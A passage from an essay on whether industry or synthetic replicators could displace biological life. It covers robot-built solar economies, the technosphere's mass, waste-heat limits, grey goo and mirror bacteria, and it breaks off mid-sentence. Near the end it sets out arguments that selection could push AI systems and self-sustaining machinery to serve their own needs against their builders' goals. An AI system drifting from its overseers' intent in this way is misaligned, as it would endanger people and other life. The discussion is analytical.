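Energy is the slowest sector to reproduce. Once the economy runs on solar power, the payback time for electricity is about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year even before other sectors slow it. Binder therefore asked how light a solar power system could be. Ordinary panels last 25 years, which is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months, so his need to last only one year. They are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll them and staple them to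 the ground. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that work at a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, would supply power at night.

With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, this system would return the energy in its materials in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also cost energy, and fast growth makes that cost heavier, because young machines have produced little to set against it. Binder estimates that this adds 154 × g days to the payback time, with g as the daily growth rate. At the maximum rate, g times the total payback time equals one:

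10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Construction delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Slow transport between factories could lengthen it further, but the energy system could still double within about a month in all of Binder's designs.

Some of the components are unproven, including a catalyst in the batteries that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The system would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though there are possible substitutes. It would hardly need living things. The plastic would come from coal, oil and gas, which are the remains of organisms, but there is far more of these fuels than the panels would require.

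### From 18 terawatts to 6,000

Binder's tables run from 18 terawatts, about the world's present power use, to 6,000 terawatts, which would require covering all the land on Earth with panels. That is a 333-fold increase, or about 8.4 doublings, which would take 8.4 years at one doubling a year, or less than nine months at one a month. At either rate, half the land would still be free of panels one doubling before the end.

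These times are lower limits. They assume abundant robot labour, no delays from permits, lawsuits, strikes or disputes over land ownership, and no consumption of anything that could go into expansion. If people reinvested only half of output, Binder's doubling time of about a year would become 20 months. The one-month case also covers only the energy system. The rest of the economy would have to keep up, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and silicon chips could grow more slowly, because their supply chains are longer and their limits are hard to work out from physics.

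The maximum rates also apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects that even if AGI arrived immediately, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automated production, with machines that replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically. But Binder's figures cannot show whether production will become fully automated. The forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Part 1 acknowledges much of this. It treats the usual forecasts of slow growth as forecasts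 that full automation won't happen, and says they may be right.

### What cells do better

Cells achieved closure billions of years ago. A cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic microbe, makes all its own working parts, including ribosomes, which SpudCell can't make for itself. It needs sunlight, water, carbon dioxide, some nitrogen and a few mineral salts. It works at ordinary temperatures, whereas an aluminium smelter runs at nearly 1,000 °C. Six common elements make up almost all of its mass. Freitas and Zachary likewise planned their factory around a small number of plentiful elements.

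The fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double in a couple of hours, partly because they are so small that materials have only a tiny distance to travel. Small machines benefit from this too. An engineer commenting on Part 3 calculated that a machine shop built at one-fifth normal size could copy itself in about five weeks.

A cell also needs far less information. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a description of their seed factory would take 272 billion bits. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, which can live on sugar and salts, holds about nine million, or one thirty-thousandth as much. Von Neumann suggested why when he remarked that a gene probably contains only "general pointers", not a full description of what it helps to build. Protein chains fold into shape and drift into place by themselves, whereas a gearbox has to be assembled.

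Cells can't do most of what we use industry for. As Binder points out, algae don't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy across a continent. Algae double quickly and could in theory outgrow any factory, but in practice they run out of nutrients or get eaten. Machines that doubled only once a year could still end up occupying more of the Earth than algae, if they faced fewer limits on their growth.

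### Who builds the robots now

Robots began making robots decades ago, in a limited sense. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would manufacture other robots with only 100 supervisors, according to Freitas and Zachary. But a plant like that machines and assembles parts from materials that other companies supply, so it covers only one part of a very long supply chain.

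The rest of the chain had not been automated by August 2026, when Binder wrote that the factories and machines needed to automate production did not yet exist. AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Prices had fallen, with the Chinese company Unitree selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and Tesla reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But these robots could not yet staff the factories that made them, and Binder put the output of autonomous robots at close to zero.

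Chipmaking is the hardest step to do without people. In a modern chip plant, automatic vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, but people install, tune and repair the machines. People at many specialist companies also make the lenses, lasers and ultra-pure chemicals the plant needs. A new plant needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work, and Part 3 lists this adjustment among the delays that even AI could not eliminate.

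Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* disputed how much this matters. One thought chipmaking might limit growth by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could make up for slow construction by starting more plants. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his broader sectors. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and that older types would be much easier. A robot economy might manage with those, though with less computing power.

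Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect such bottlenecks to matter a great deal. They argue that production has weak links, tasks that limit total output however well the others go. Growth eventually explodes in their main scenario, but it accelerates slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060.

Binder argues that people freed from automated tasks could move to the ones that remain. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Some tasks are harder to move into than others, and a former lorry driver can't quickly learn to align the mirrors in a lithography machine. But if Binder is right, industry could grow enormously, and take a great deal of land and energy from other organisms, long before it reached full closure.

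## Industry's growing share of land, energy and materials

Industry has already taken land, energy and raw materials on a planetary scale, with people doing the work. Not all of this came at the expense of other organisms. Forests, for example, were not using the limestone that went into cement. Whether this record points towards displacement depends on which resources machines and organisms both need.

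### A trillion tonnes of each

The best-known comparison is by weight. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compared the mass of all the solid objects that people have made and still use with the dry mass of everything alive. It estimated both at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, with the human-made total overtaking the living one in 2020, give or take six years.

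The researchers estimated the human-made total from industrial accounts of how much concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal, wood, glass and plastic enters and leaves use each year. They estimated the living total by starting from an earlier census of life on Earth and working back to 1900. Crops and cattle count as living, while the timber in a roof counts as human-made. They calculated the six-year margin by running the comparison 10,000 times, varying the inputs within their uncertainties (16% for biomass and 6% for human-made mass).

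In 1900 human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of biomass. It now grows by 30 billion tonnes a year, so the average person adds more than their own body weight every week. Elhacham and colleagues say it doubles roughly every 20 years, although it doubled five times in the 120 years after 1900, or once every 24 years. Biomass changed little over the same period.

The date when human-made mass exceeds the mass of living things depends on what one counts. Including demolished buildings and other waste makes it earlier, and including the water in living things makes it later. In Scientific American's *Human-Made Stuff Now Outweighs All Life on Earth*, the geologist Colin Waters argues for also counting the rock and soil that people move to reach the materials they want. For example, miners process a great deal of ore to make a gold wedding ring that weighs a few grams.

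| What counts | Crossover year |
|---|---|
| Human-made mass in a wider sense, including material moved in mining and dredging (Waters) | 1977 |
| Objects in use plus waste, against dry biomass | 2013 ± 5 |
| Objects in use, against dry biomass | 2020 ± 6 |
| Objects in use plus waste, against biomass with its water | 2031 ± 9 |
| Objects in use, against biomass with its water | 2037 ± 10 |

The environmental scientist Erle Ellis liked the study's illustrations of human influence but doubted that anyone could date the crossover precisely, because there are so many ways to do the sum and so many uncertain numbers in it. "This is not a question of scientific precision," he told Stone (2020), in *Human-made materials now equal weight of all life on Earth*. The sixty-year spread in the table supports his doubt. The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz thought the overall pattern would hold whatever statistics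 were used, and he is right too, since no plausible definition would remove a thirtyfold rise. But the crossover itself has no physical significance.

### Roads, houses and machines

Human-made structures and machines, viewed as one connected system, are often called the technosphere. In *Delineating the technosphere*, Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025) sorted its trillion tonnes by purpose. About half is buildings, mostly homes, and about a third is transport infrastructure, chiefly roads. Less than 2% can move, but this still amounts to about 17 billion tonnes of vehicles, machinery and other objects, close to the live weight of all the animals on Earth.

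Only a small part of the technosphere is used to make more of it. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that the mines, refineries, factories and building equipment used for this weigh about 69 billion tonnes, or 7% of the total, and that only about 5 billion tonnes of that is movable machinery. These figures could be wrong by a factor of three to five. Even so, most of the technosphere clearly exists to shelter and transport people, and a machine economy without people would have little use for bedrooms or sewers.

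Concrete also has no heredity. A block of flats doesn't produce other blocks of flats, and its design spreads only when architects copy it. An increase in concrete is therefore not an increase in synthetic life, just as the limestone that corals deposit is not a new kind of organism.

There is one way in which the technosphere differs from a reef or a termite mound. A mound helps to build more mounds only by keeping termites alive, but lorries, roads and steelworks directly speed up the making of more lorries, roads and steelworks. Galbraith and colleagues call this autocatalysis, and describe it with the equation

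dT/dt = c × T

where T is the mass of the technosphere and c is its growth rate. Since 1900 a constant rate of 3.6% a year fits the data well. The technosphere has outgrown the human population, from 18 tonnes per person to 140. But c isn't a property of the machinery. It depends on labour, skill, the supply of resources and how societies organise themselves, and people could bring it down to zero. Galbraith and colleagues stress that a system can speed up its own growth without being autonomous.

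Almost all this material came from rock, and industry has used only a tiny fraction of the rock that exists. Extracting and using it harms organisms mainly through pollution and through the land that mines, roads and buildings cover.

### What organisms have lost so far

Elhacham and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since agriculture began, from about two trillion tonnes to one, as people cleared and managed forests. The loss was mostly due to farming, and much of the clearing happened long before there were factories. The crops that replaced some of this vegetation weigh only about 0.01 trillion tonnes.

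Ecologists also measure how much of each year's plant growth people take. The standard measure counts both the growth that people harvest and the growth that is lost because a field or car park produces less than the natural vegetation would. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* maps this measure year by year. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites a classic estimate by Peter Vitousek and colleagues that humans take about 33% of all plant growth on land, and a later estimate of 60 to 100% in some regions. More recent global estimates are closer to a quarter.

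Taking plant growth from an ecosystem can damage it well before the plants are gone. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) combined a measure of this removal with one of ecological disruption, using a computer model of the world's vegetation. It found that 60% of land was beyond its local safe limit and 38% was at high risk. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (2025) puts the figures for 1900 at 37% and 14%. *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a less severe picture, classing 43% of land as very little modified and 10% as highly modified. The two results are compatible because a forest can look almost untouched on a map of roads and fields while its water, carbon and nitrogen cycles are changing.

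Most of the land people have converted is farmland. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) puts farmland at about 9.5% of Earth's whole surface, including oceans, and towns and cities at only 0.2%. So far, people have mainly replaced wild organisms with farmed ones. Industry made this much easier by supplying tractors and fertiliser, but farmland is still occupied by organisms rather than machinery.

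The technosphere uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), which Galbraith and colleagues put at roughly half the energy that land plants store in growth above ground. Most of it still comes from coal, oil and gas, so industry runs mainly on sunlight that plants captured millions of years ago. Switching to solar power would make industry compete with living plants for today's sunlight.

### Leaves and solar panels

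Land plants store 18.6 × 10²⁰ joules a year in new growth, or about 59 terawatts, according to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub. Sunlight reaches the land at an average of roughly 185 watts per square metre, counting nights and winters, or some 28,000 terawatts in total. Plants therefore store about 0.2% of this energy.

Ordinary solar panels convert more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. A good crop may store 1 or 2% over its growing season, and the theoretical ceiling for photosynthesis is around 5 or 6%. Leaves can use only about half the energy in sunlight, and they lose more in the chemistry of making sugar. Plants then burn about half of that sugar to stay alive. Much land is also too dry, cold or poor in nutrients for dense growth.

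A square metre of solar panel yields about 37 watts on average, compared with 0.4 watts for typical plant-covered land. This comparison slightly favours the panel, because the figure for plants excludes the energy they use to build and maintain themselves. Making a panel takes about as much energy as it yields in a year, but it lasts 25 years or more, so subtracting this changes little. Unlike plants, a panel can't grow, repair itself or make another panel.

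Whether the panels' efficiency helps or harms other organisms depends on energy demand. At 37 watts per square metre, meeting today's demand of 20 terawatts would take about 540,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of mainland France and less than half a percent of the world's land. Fuel crops that stored 1% of the sunlight would need twenty times as much. Solar power would be one of the least damaging ways to meet demand if it levelled off. If demand kept doubling, a landowner who wanted only energy would have no reason to keep a meadow, and panels would eventually cover all the land, as in Binder's 6,000-terawatt case.

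A continuous cover of panels would starve the ecosystem beneath it. Green plants would die first, then the animals that eat them, and then their predators. Fungi and soil microbes could live on dead wood and roots for years. Rain would also become scarcer far inland, where much of it comes from water that vegetation has returned to the air. Biological life would lose nearly all its share of the land, but it would still exist. Ocean plankton, which carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis, would still have sunlight, and microbes deep in rock would still have the chemical energy they live on.

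Actual solar farms are much milder because they leave gaps between the rows, where grass grows and sheep can graze. In dry places, the shade can also help plants by saving water.

### The waste-heat limit

Fusion or another compact energy source could use less land, but it would still produce heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. Heat from sources other than sunlight adds to the amount Earth already has to radiate.

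A useful benchmark is the heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the same heating would take

3.9 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2,000 terawatts.

World energy use in 2022 was 180,000 terawatt-hours, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. Dividing by the hours in a year gives 20.5 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre, which is tiny beside the 2.7 from greenhouse gases. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly tenfold per century, the time to reach the benchmark would be

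ln(2,000 / 20.5) / ln(1.023) ≈ 200 years.

None of the inputs changes the date much. Using an older figure of 3.7 watts for doubled carbon dioxide makes it less than three years earlier. Leaving out the solar, wind and water power in today's total, which add little heat, delays it by a decade at most. At 2% growth, which Balbi and Lingam give as the average for the industrial era, it would take about 230 years.

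Their formula for the planet's temperature gives a warming of 1.2 °C at this point. It leaves out the feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and melting ice, that raise the expected warming from doubled carbon dioxide to about 3 °C, and Balbi and Lingam regard their temperatures as underestimates. They also consider two higher thresholds. At 6 °C of rapid warming, one set of ecological models predicts a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C, a planet enters a "moist greenhouse" and can begin to lose its water to space. The formula gives these powers and times:

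| Threshold | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Power (terawatts) | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heating as doubled carbon dioxide | 3.9 | 2,000 | 200 | 460 |
| 6 °C of warming | 20 | 10,000 | 270 | 630 |
| 42 °C of warming | 170 | 88,000 | 370 | 840 |

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) extends the calculation to a surface temperature of 100 °C. At 2.3% growth, Balbi and Lingam's formula puts that temperature only about 40 years after the moist greenhouse. Efficiency can only delay this warming. Even if technology cut the waste heat from every process by nine-tenths, growth at the same rate would cancel the reduction in a century.

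Solar power on the ground is partly exempt from the limit, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from replacing pale surfaces with dark panels. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this heat is at most 30% of the energy captured, but they count all the light a panel absorbs as usable. A black panel that turned a fifth of the light into electricity could add more heat than the electricity it supplied if it covered pale desert sand, but would add very little if it covered dark forest. If panels covered all the land and reflected ten percentage points less sunlight than the surfaces they replaced, the planet would absorb roughly 2,800 terawatts more, which exceeds the 2,000-terawatt benchmark.

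Waste heat from industry would harm organisms before it stopped machines. Mammals cannot survive long in humid heat much above 35 °C, while computer chips routinely run at 80 °C. The limit that heat sets on industrial growth therefore protects biological life only if whoever runs industry wants a liveable climate or depends on organisms that need one. They might also avoid the limit for a while by reflecting 1 or 2% of incoming sunlight back to space, or by moving the most energy-intensive industry off Earth.

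*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) compares the technosphere's carbon dioxide with the oxygen that early photosynthetic organisms released as waste. That oxygen was toxic to many of the microbes then alive and caused a mass extinction among them. The survivors lost most of the planet's surface, but their relatives still live where oxygen doesn't reach, in mud, deep sediments and animal guts.

### Ten versions of the year 3000

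All these calculations assume exponential growth, which may not continue. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagined Earth's technosphere a thousand years from now without that assumption, mainly to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They listed 5,760 combinations of economic, political, social and technological conditions and discarded the inconsistent ones, which left ten scenarios. They used the AI model Claude to draft descriptions and arguments about which conditions fitted together, but made the decisions themselves.

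| Scenario | Energy use across the solar system (terawatts) | Yearly growth | Earth's surface built over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 60 | 0.12% | 31% |
| Wild West | 250 | 0.26% | 6% |
| Golden Age | 25 | None | 1% |
| Living with the Land | 1 | None | 0.06% |
| Transhumanism | 100 | None | 90% |
| Sword of Damocles | 600 | 0.35% | 80% |
| Restoration | 10 | None | 0.1% |
| Ouroboros | 60 | Boom and collapse | 3% |
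| Deus Ex Machina | 300,000 | 0.98% | None visible |
| Out of Eden | 60 | None | None visible |

Growth has stopped in five of the ten scenarios, in two of them after a collapse, but this doesn't always help the rest of nature. In "Transhumanism", energy use is steady, but people have built over 90% of Earth and redesigned its organisms to suit their taste. Growth is fastest in "Deus Ex Machina", where a civilisation of sentient AI leaves to build across the solar system and Earth's biosphere remains intact. It is the only scenario in which energy use passes 2,000 terawatts, almost all of it away from Earth. The effect on organisms in these scenarios depends more on where the technosphere is and what its owners want than on how fast it grows. A follow-up with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), similarly suggests that expansion and energy use may not be closely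 linked.

However, the scenarios are weak evidence about displacement. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed that humans would survive, so none of the ten scenarios could have ended with humans being replaced. They give no probabilities, and they warn against treating how often a feature appears as a probability. They also calculated energy use by multiplying population by a fixed 75 billion joules per person per year, so their method would assign no energy use to an industrial economy without people.

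### Where the trend leads

The technosphere cannot keep growing at its present rate for very long. At 3.6% a year, it would outweigh the Earth in a little over 600 years. Growth was much slower over most of history, averaging below 0.1% a year. Galbraith and colleagues calculate that growth of 3% a year would imply a technosphere of one tonne in about 1330, when the Great Pyramid of Giza, which weighs some six million tonnes, was already nearly four thousand years old. The last century was exceptional, probably because of fossil fuels, so a curve fitted to it cannot be used to predict future growth.

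If growth continues even for a few more decades, people will take more land for food, housing and energy, and wild species will keep losing habitat. This is the mildest form of displacement, and so far it has mostly favoured farmed plants and animals. It gives little reason to expect the replacement of biological life, because people both built the technosphere and used what it produced throughout the period in which these trends arose.

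The evidence would be different if the technosphere kept growing while the human population and its consumption fell, and if mines, power stations and factories that supplied one another made up a rising share of it. Nobody has yet observed this worldwide.

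## Self-replicating nanomachines and mirror bacteria

Synthetic life could also spread without industry if the replicators were small and could find their own food. Bacteria colonised the planet this way, without intelligence or an economy. Two kinds of synthetic replicator have been proposed, but nobody has made either. One is a microscopic machine that would eat organisms or crowd them out. The other is a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules, which other organisms might be unable to fight off.

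### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described self-replicating nanomachines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on building things atom by atom. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. He also imagined omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could blow about like pollen, multiply quickly and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this scenario grey goo, though Drexler pointed out that the machines would not have to be grey or gooey.

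Drexler's comparison with solar cells covers only how a plant captures sunlight, which is the easy part. His artificial plants would also have to gather minerals, repair themselves and reproduce.

Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, calculated how fast self-replicating nanomachines could spread in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Ecophagy means eating the ecosystem. Freitas assumed the machines would be made largely of carbon in a diamond-like form. Carbon is scarce in rock, but living things are about 23% carbon by weight and also contain fuel, so they would be the best raw material available.

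Freitas estimated that the smallest machine able to digest every kind of organism would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. With unlimited exponential growth, the time to turn the biosphere's carbon into machines would be

100 seconds × ln(final mass / starting mass) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

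or just over two hours.

Several things would slow the machines down. From a single starting point, the wind would need about a month to carry them round the world. Organisms contain little sulphur, and collecting enough of it for existing designs could make each generation take up to 41 times as long. Waste heat is harder to get round. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. If the machines released 10¹⁶ watts, or 10,000 terawatts, they would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, which he took as the point where climate measurements would immediately reveal them. At that rate, consuming the biosphere would take

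(5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg) / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect.

This estimate is too long. The 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms is the live weight of the whole biosphere, and Freitas calculates that only 23% of it could become machines. Counting only the machines cuts the time to between four and five months. His figure for the carbon in living things is also about twice the current estimate, and correcting it halves that to about two months. But this is still several hundred times as long as two hours, and would give people a chance to respond.

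Machines could avoid detection by working slowly, but they would still have to remove biomass faster than it regrows. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year.

Freitas's case for early warning is weaker for machines that don't eat organisms. Self-replicating airborne dust that used sunlight and carbon dioxide could in theory block out the Sun in two days. Existing instruments could detect 1% dimming, but that would come only three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would give more warning. He also described rock-eating "lichens", which would need 2.6 years to match the biosphere's mass. These lichens come closest to Drexler's plants, because they would displace organisms by taking their sunlight.

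Freitas proposed satellite surveillance and a moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators made of non-biological hardware. Many of his other defences were themselves nanomachines, such as a fleet that would drag a fine net through the atmosphere. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas later co-wrote, accepts that such defences would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also includes the computer scientist Bill Joy's objection that a planetary shield of this kind would be too dangerous to use.

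### Why manufacturers would not need them

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that nobody needed to build such machines, a case he and Chris Phoenix made in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that don't replicate themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision. A small factory could hold its tools in place and run on prepared chemicals, with outside power and instructions. It could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but neither factory could move about, digest material from its surroundings or mutate.

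A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment for moving and for finding and digesting food, and copy all of it every time it reproduced, which would make it a poor tool for manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics allows such machines, but concluded that building one would take deliberate, difficult work for very little gain. They wanted a ban on anything resembling one.

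Phoenix and Drexler's argument implies that an industrial accident is much less likely and that there is no commercial motive to build replicators. Someone could still build them as a weapon, though Phoenix and Drexler expected other nanotechnology weapons to be easier to make and more attractive to governments.

Other critics doubted that the danger was real. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* calls grey goo imaginary because nobody knows how to build an assembler, a machine that puts things together atom by atom. It adds that assemblers could not travel far and would run out of raw material. Freitas's figures count against the second objection, since organisms hold plenty of carbon and wind can carry dust around the world. The first objection still holds, because as of 2026 nobody knows how to build an assembler.

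### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their DNA and RNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse the handedness of all its chiral molecules. Left alone with suitable food, it would work as well as its ordinary counterpart. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all these molecules would have to flip at once.

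In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that such cells could be very dangerous. The first author, Kate Adamala, later co-led the work on SpudCell.

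In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak recalls thinking that a mirror bacterium could never cause disease, because pathogens have highly evolved mechanisms for getting past a host's defences. He and his colleagues later decided that a mirror bacterium might not need such mechanisms. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually kills them after recognising chiral molecules on their surfaces. It might fail to recognise the mirror versions of these molecules, and mirror bacteria could then multiply unchecked.

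In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, David Relman, another of the 38, compares this to everyone having a profound immune deficiency towards one organism. Plants may be equally exposed. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist who also signed the warning, told TSL, his research institute, that plants' immune receptors would most likely not detect mirror bacteria.

The evidence for this is indirect. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally alerts immune cells, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. But a commenter on the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that the body can make antibodies against many unnatural substances, and puts the chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than its ordinary counterpart below 1%. That estimate seems overconfident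 given the protein experiments, but results from proteins may not hold for living cells, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without first making one.

Outside a host, mirror bacteria would escape most of the threats that limit other bacteria. Viruses that infect bacteria need the cell's machinery to read their genes, and a mirror cell's machinery couldn't read them. Many predators might be unable to digest mirror cells, and most antibiotics made by rival microbes probably wouldn't work on them.

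### Would they starve?

The main ecological doubt is whether mirror bacteria could find food, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Many of the scientists behind the warning first assumed that the cells would starve outside a laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. They changed their minds because some nutrients have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* gives fatty acids and some products of fermentation as examples. Many microbes need only simple substances such as carbon dioxide, and their mirror versions could use the same ones.

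Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that a later modelling study suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* explains that, according to the study, mirror organisms would need large supplies of mirror sugars and amino acids, or a form of metabolism that doesn't yet exist. But Adamala and colleagues had already noted that common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow well without any chiral nutrients.

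Slow growth on a poor diet need not stop mirror bacteria from spreading, because population growth also depends on the death rate. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day, and viruses and predators kill them just as fast, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that divided only once every five days would still increase if they died at half the rate at which they divided. They could live on food too scarce to support their faster-dying competitors.

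Even if natural cells outcompeted mirror bacteria in soil and seawater, mirror bacteria would face little competition in a host's healthy tissue, which contains few other bacteria because the immune system normally kills them. The two sides may therefore both be right about different habitats. Mirror bacteria that grew poorly in the open could still be dangerous if they survived there long enough to reach new hosts.

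### Decisions so far

Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The group recommended against permitting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because evolution or human error could defeat these. They also proposed controls on some of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible, but wanted no new restrictions on work with mirror molecules for other purposes, because such molecules break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs.

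Scientists have largely accepted the main recommendation. John Glass, another of the 38, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and its governance, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The experts quoted there feared that it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks,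 but they were objecting to its restrictions on research into existing diseases.

The policy works mainly through federal funding. It strongly encourages institutions that receive none to adopt equivalent oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere in the United States would require new legislation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the government to start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and it treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. The bioethicist Henry Greely told The Scientist that there was no guarantee of stopping the research.

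### How the two cases compare

The evidence for mirror bacteria is much stronger than the evidence for self-replicating nanomachines, which consists only of calculations about devices that nobody knows how to build. Ordinary bacteria show that a cell can make all its own parts and spread around the world, and chemists can already make large mirror proteins. It remains uncertain whether anyone could assemble a whole mirror cell and how it would fare among other organisms.

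*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that nanotechnology research should not be blocked, because a ban would fail and would mostly slow down the people developing defences. Adamala and colleagues instead favour prevention for mirror bacteria, because mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only some places, such as hospitals and farms, while the bacteria spread and evolved everywhere else, including in forests.

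Omnivorous nanomachines could in theory cause the most severe displacement, the loss of nearly all life on the Earth's surface. Microbes deep in the rock would probably survive, because there is too little energy there to run the machines. But machines that fed on organisms would eventually run out of food. Unless they could switch to sunlight, they would then stop running, and nothing would replace the life they had destroyed. Drexler's artificial plants could last much longer, since they would take land and light from organisms without depending on them.

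Mirror bacteria could take some of the planet's nutrients and living space, but they would not take control of anything. In the worst case, they could cause the extinction of humans and many other animals, as well as many plants. Most ordinary microbes would probably survive, since they have no tissues to infect. Mirror bacteria would count as synthetic life because people would have designed them and they would not descend from any existing lineage. If they lasted, they would evolve into a second family of cells living alongside ordinary cells.

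## Natural selection among machines and the argument from substrate needs

Like mirror bacteria, machines might evolve, and some writers expect selection to make them harmful to organisms whatever their builders want. Defenders of the most sweeping version of this idea, substrate-needs convergence, argue that machinery able to sustain itself will drift towards serving its own physical needs and eventually make Earth uninhabitable for organisms, even if its builders gave it friendly goals.

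### Three conditions for selection

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions depends on DNA. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the more successful designs. He uses web browsers as a precedent. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working in it, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product without biological reproduction.

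Heredity of this kind needs only resemblance, not reproduction. That might matter for industry as a whole, which, like Gaia, has no population of rivals. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) describes a computer model in which units that never reproduce still evolve, because some of them change their surroundings in ways that help them persist. But the units compete with one another, so the result applies more readily to the parts of an economy than to a single global economy.

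Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

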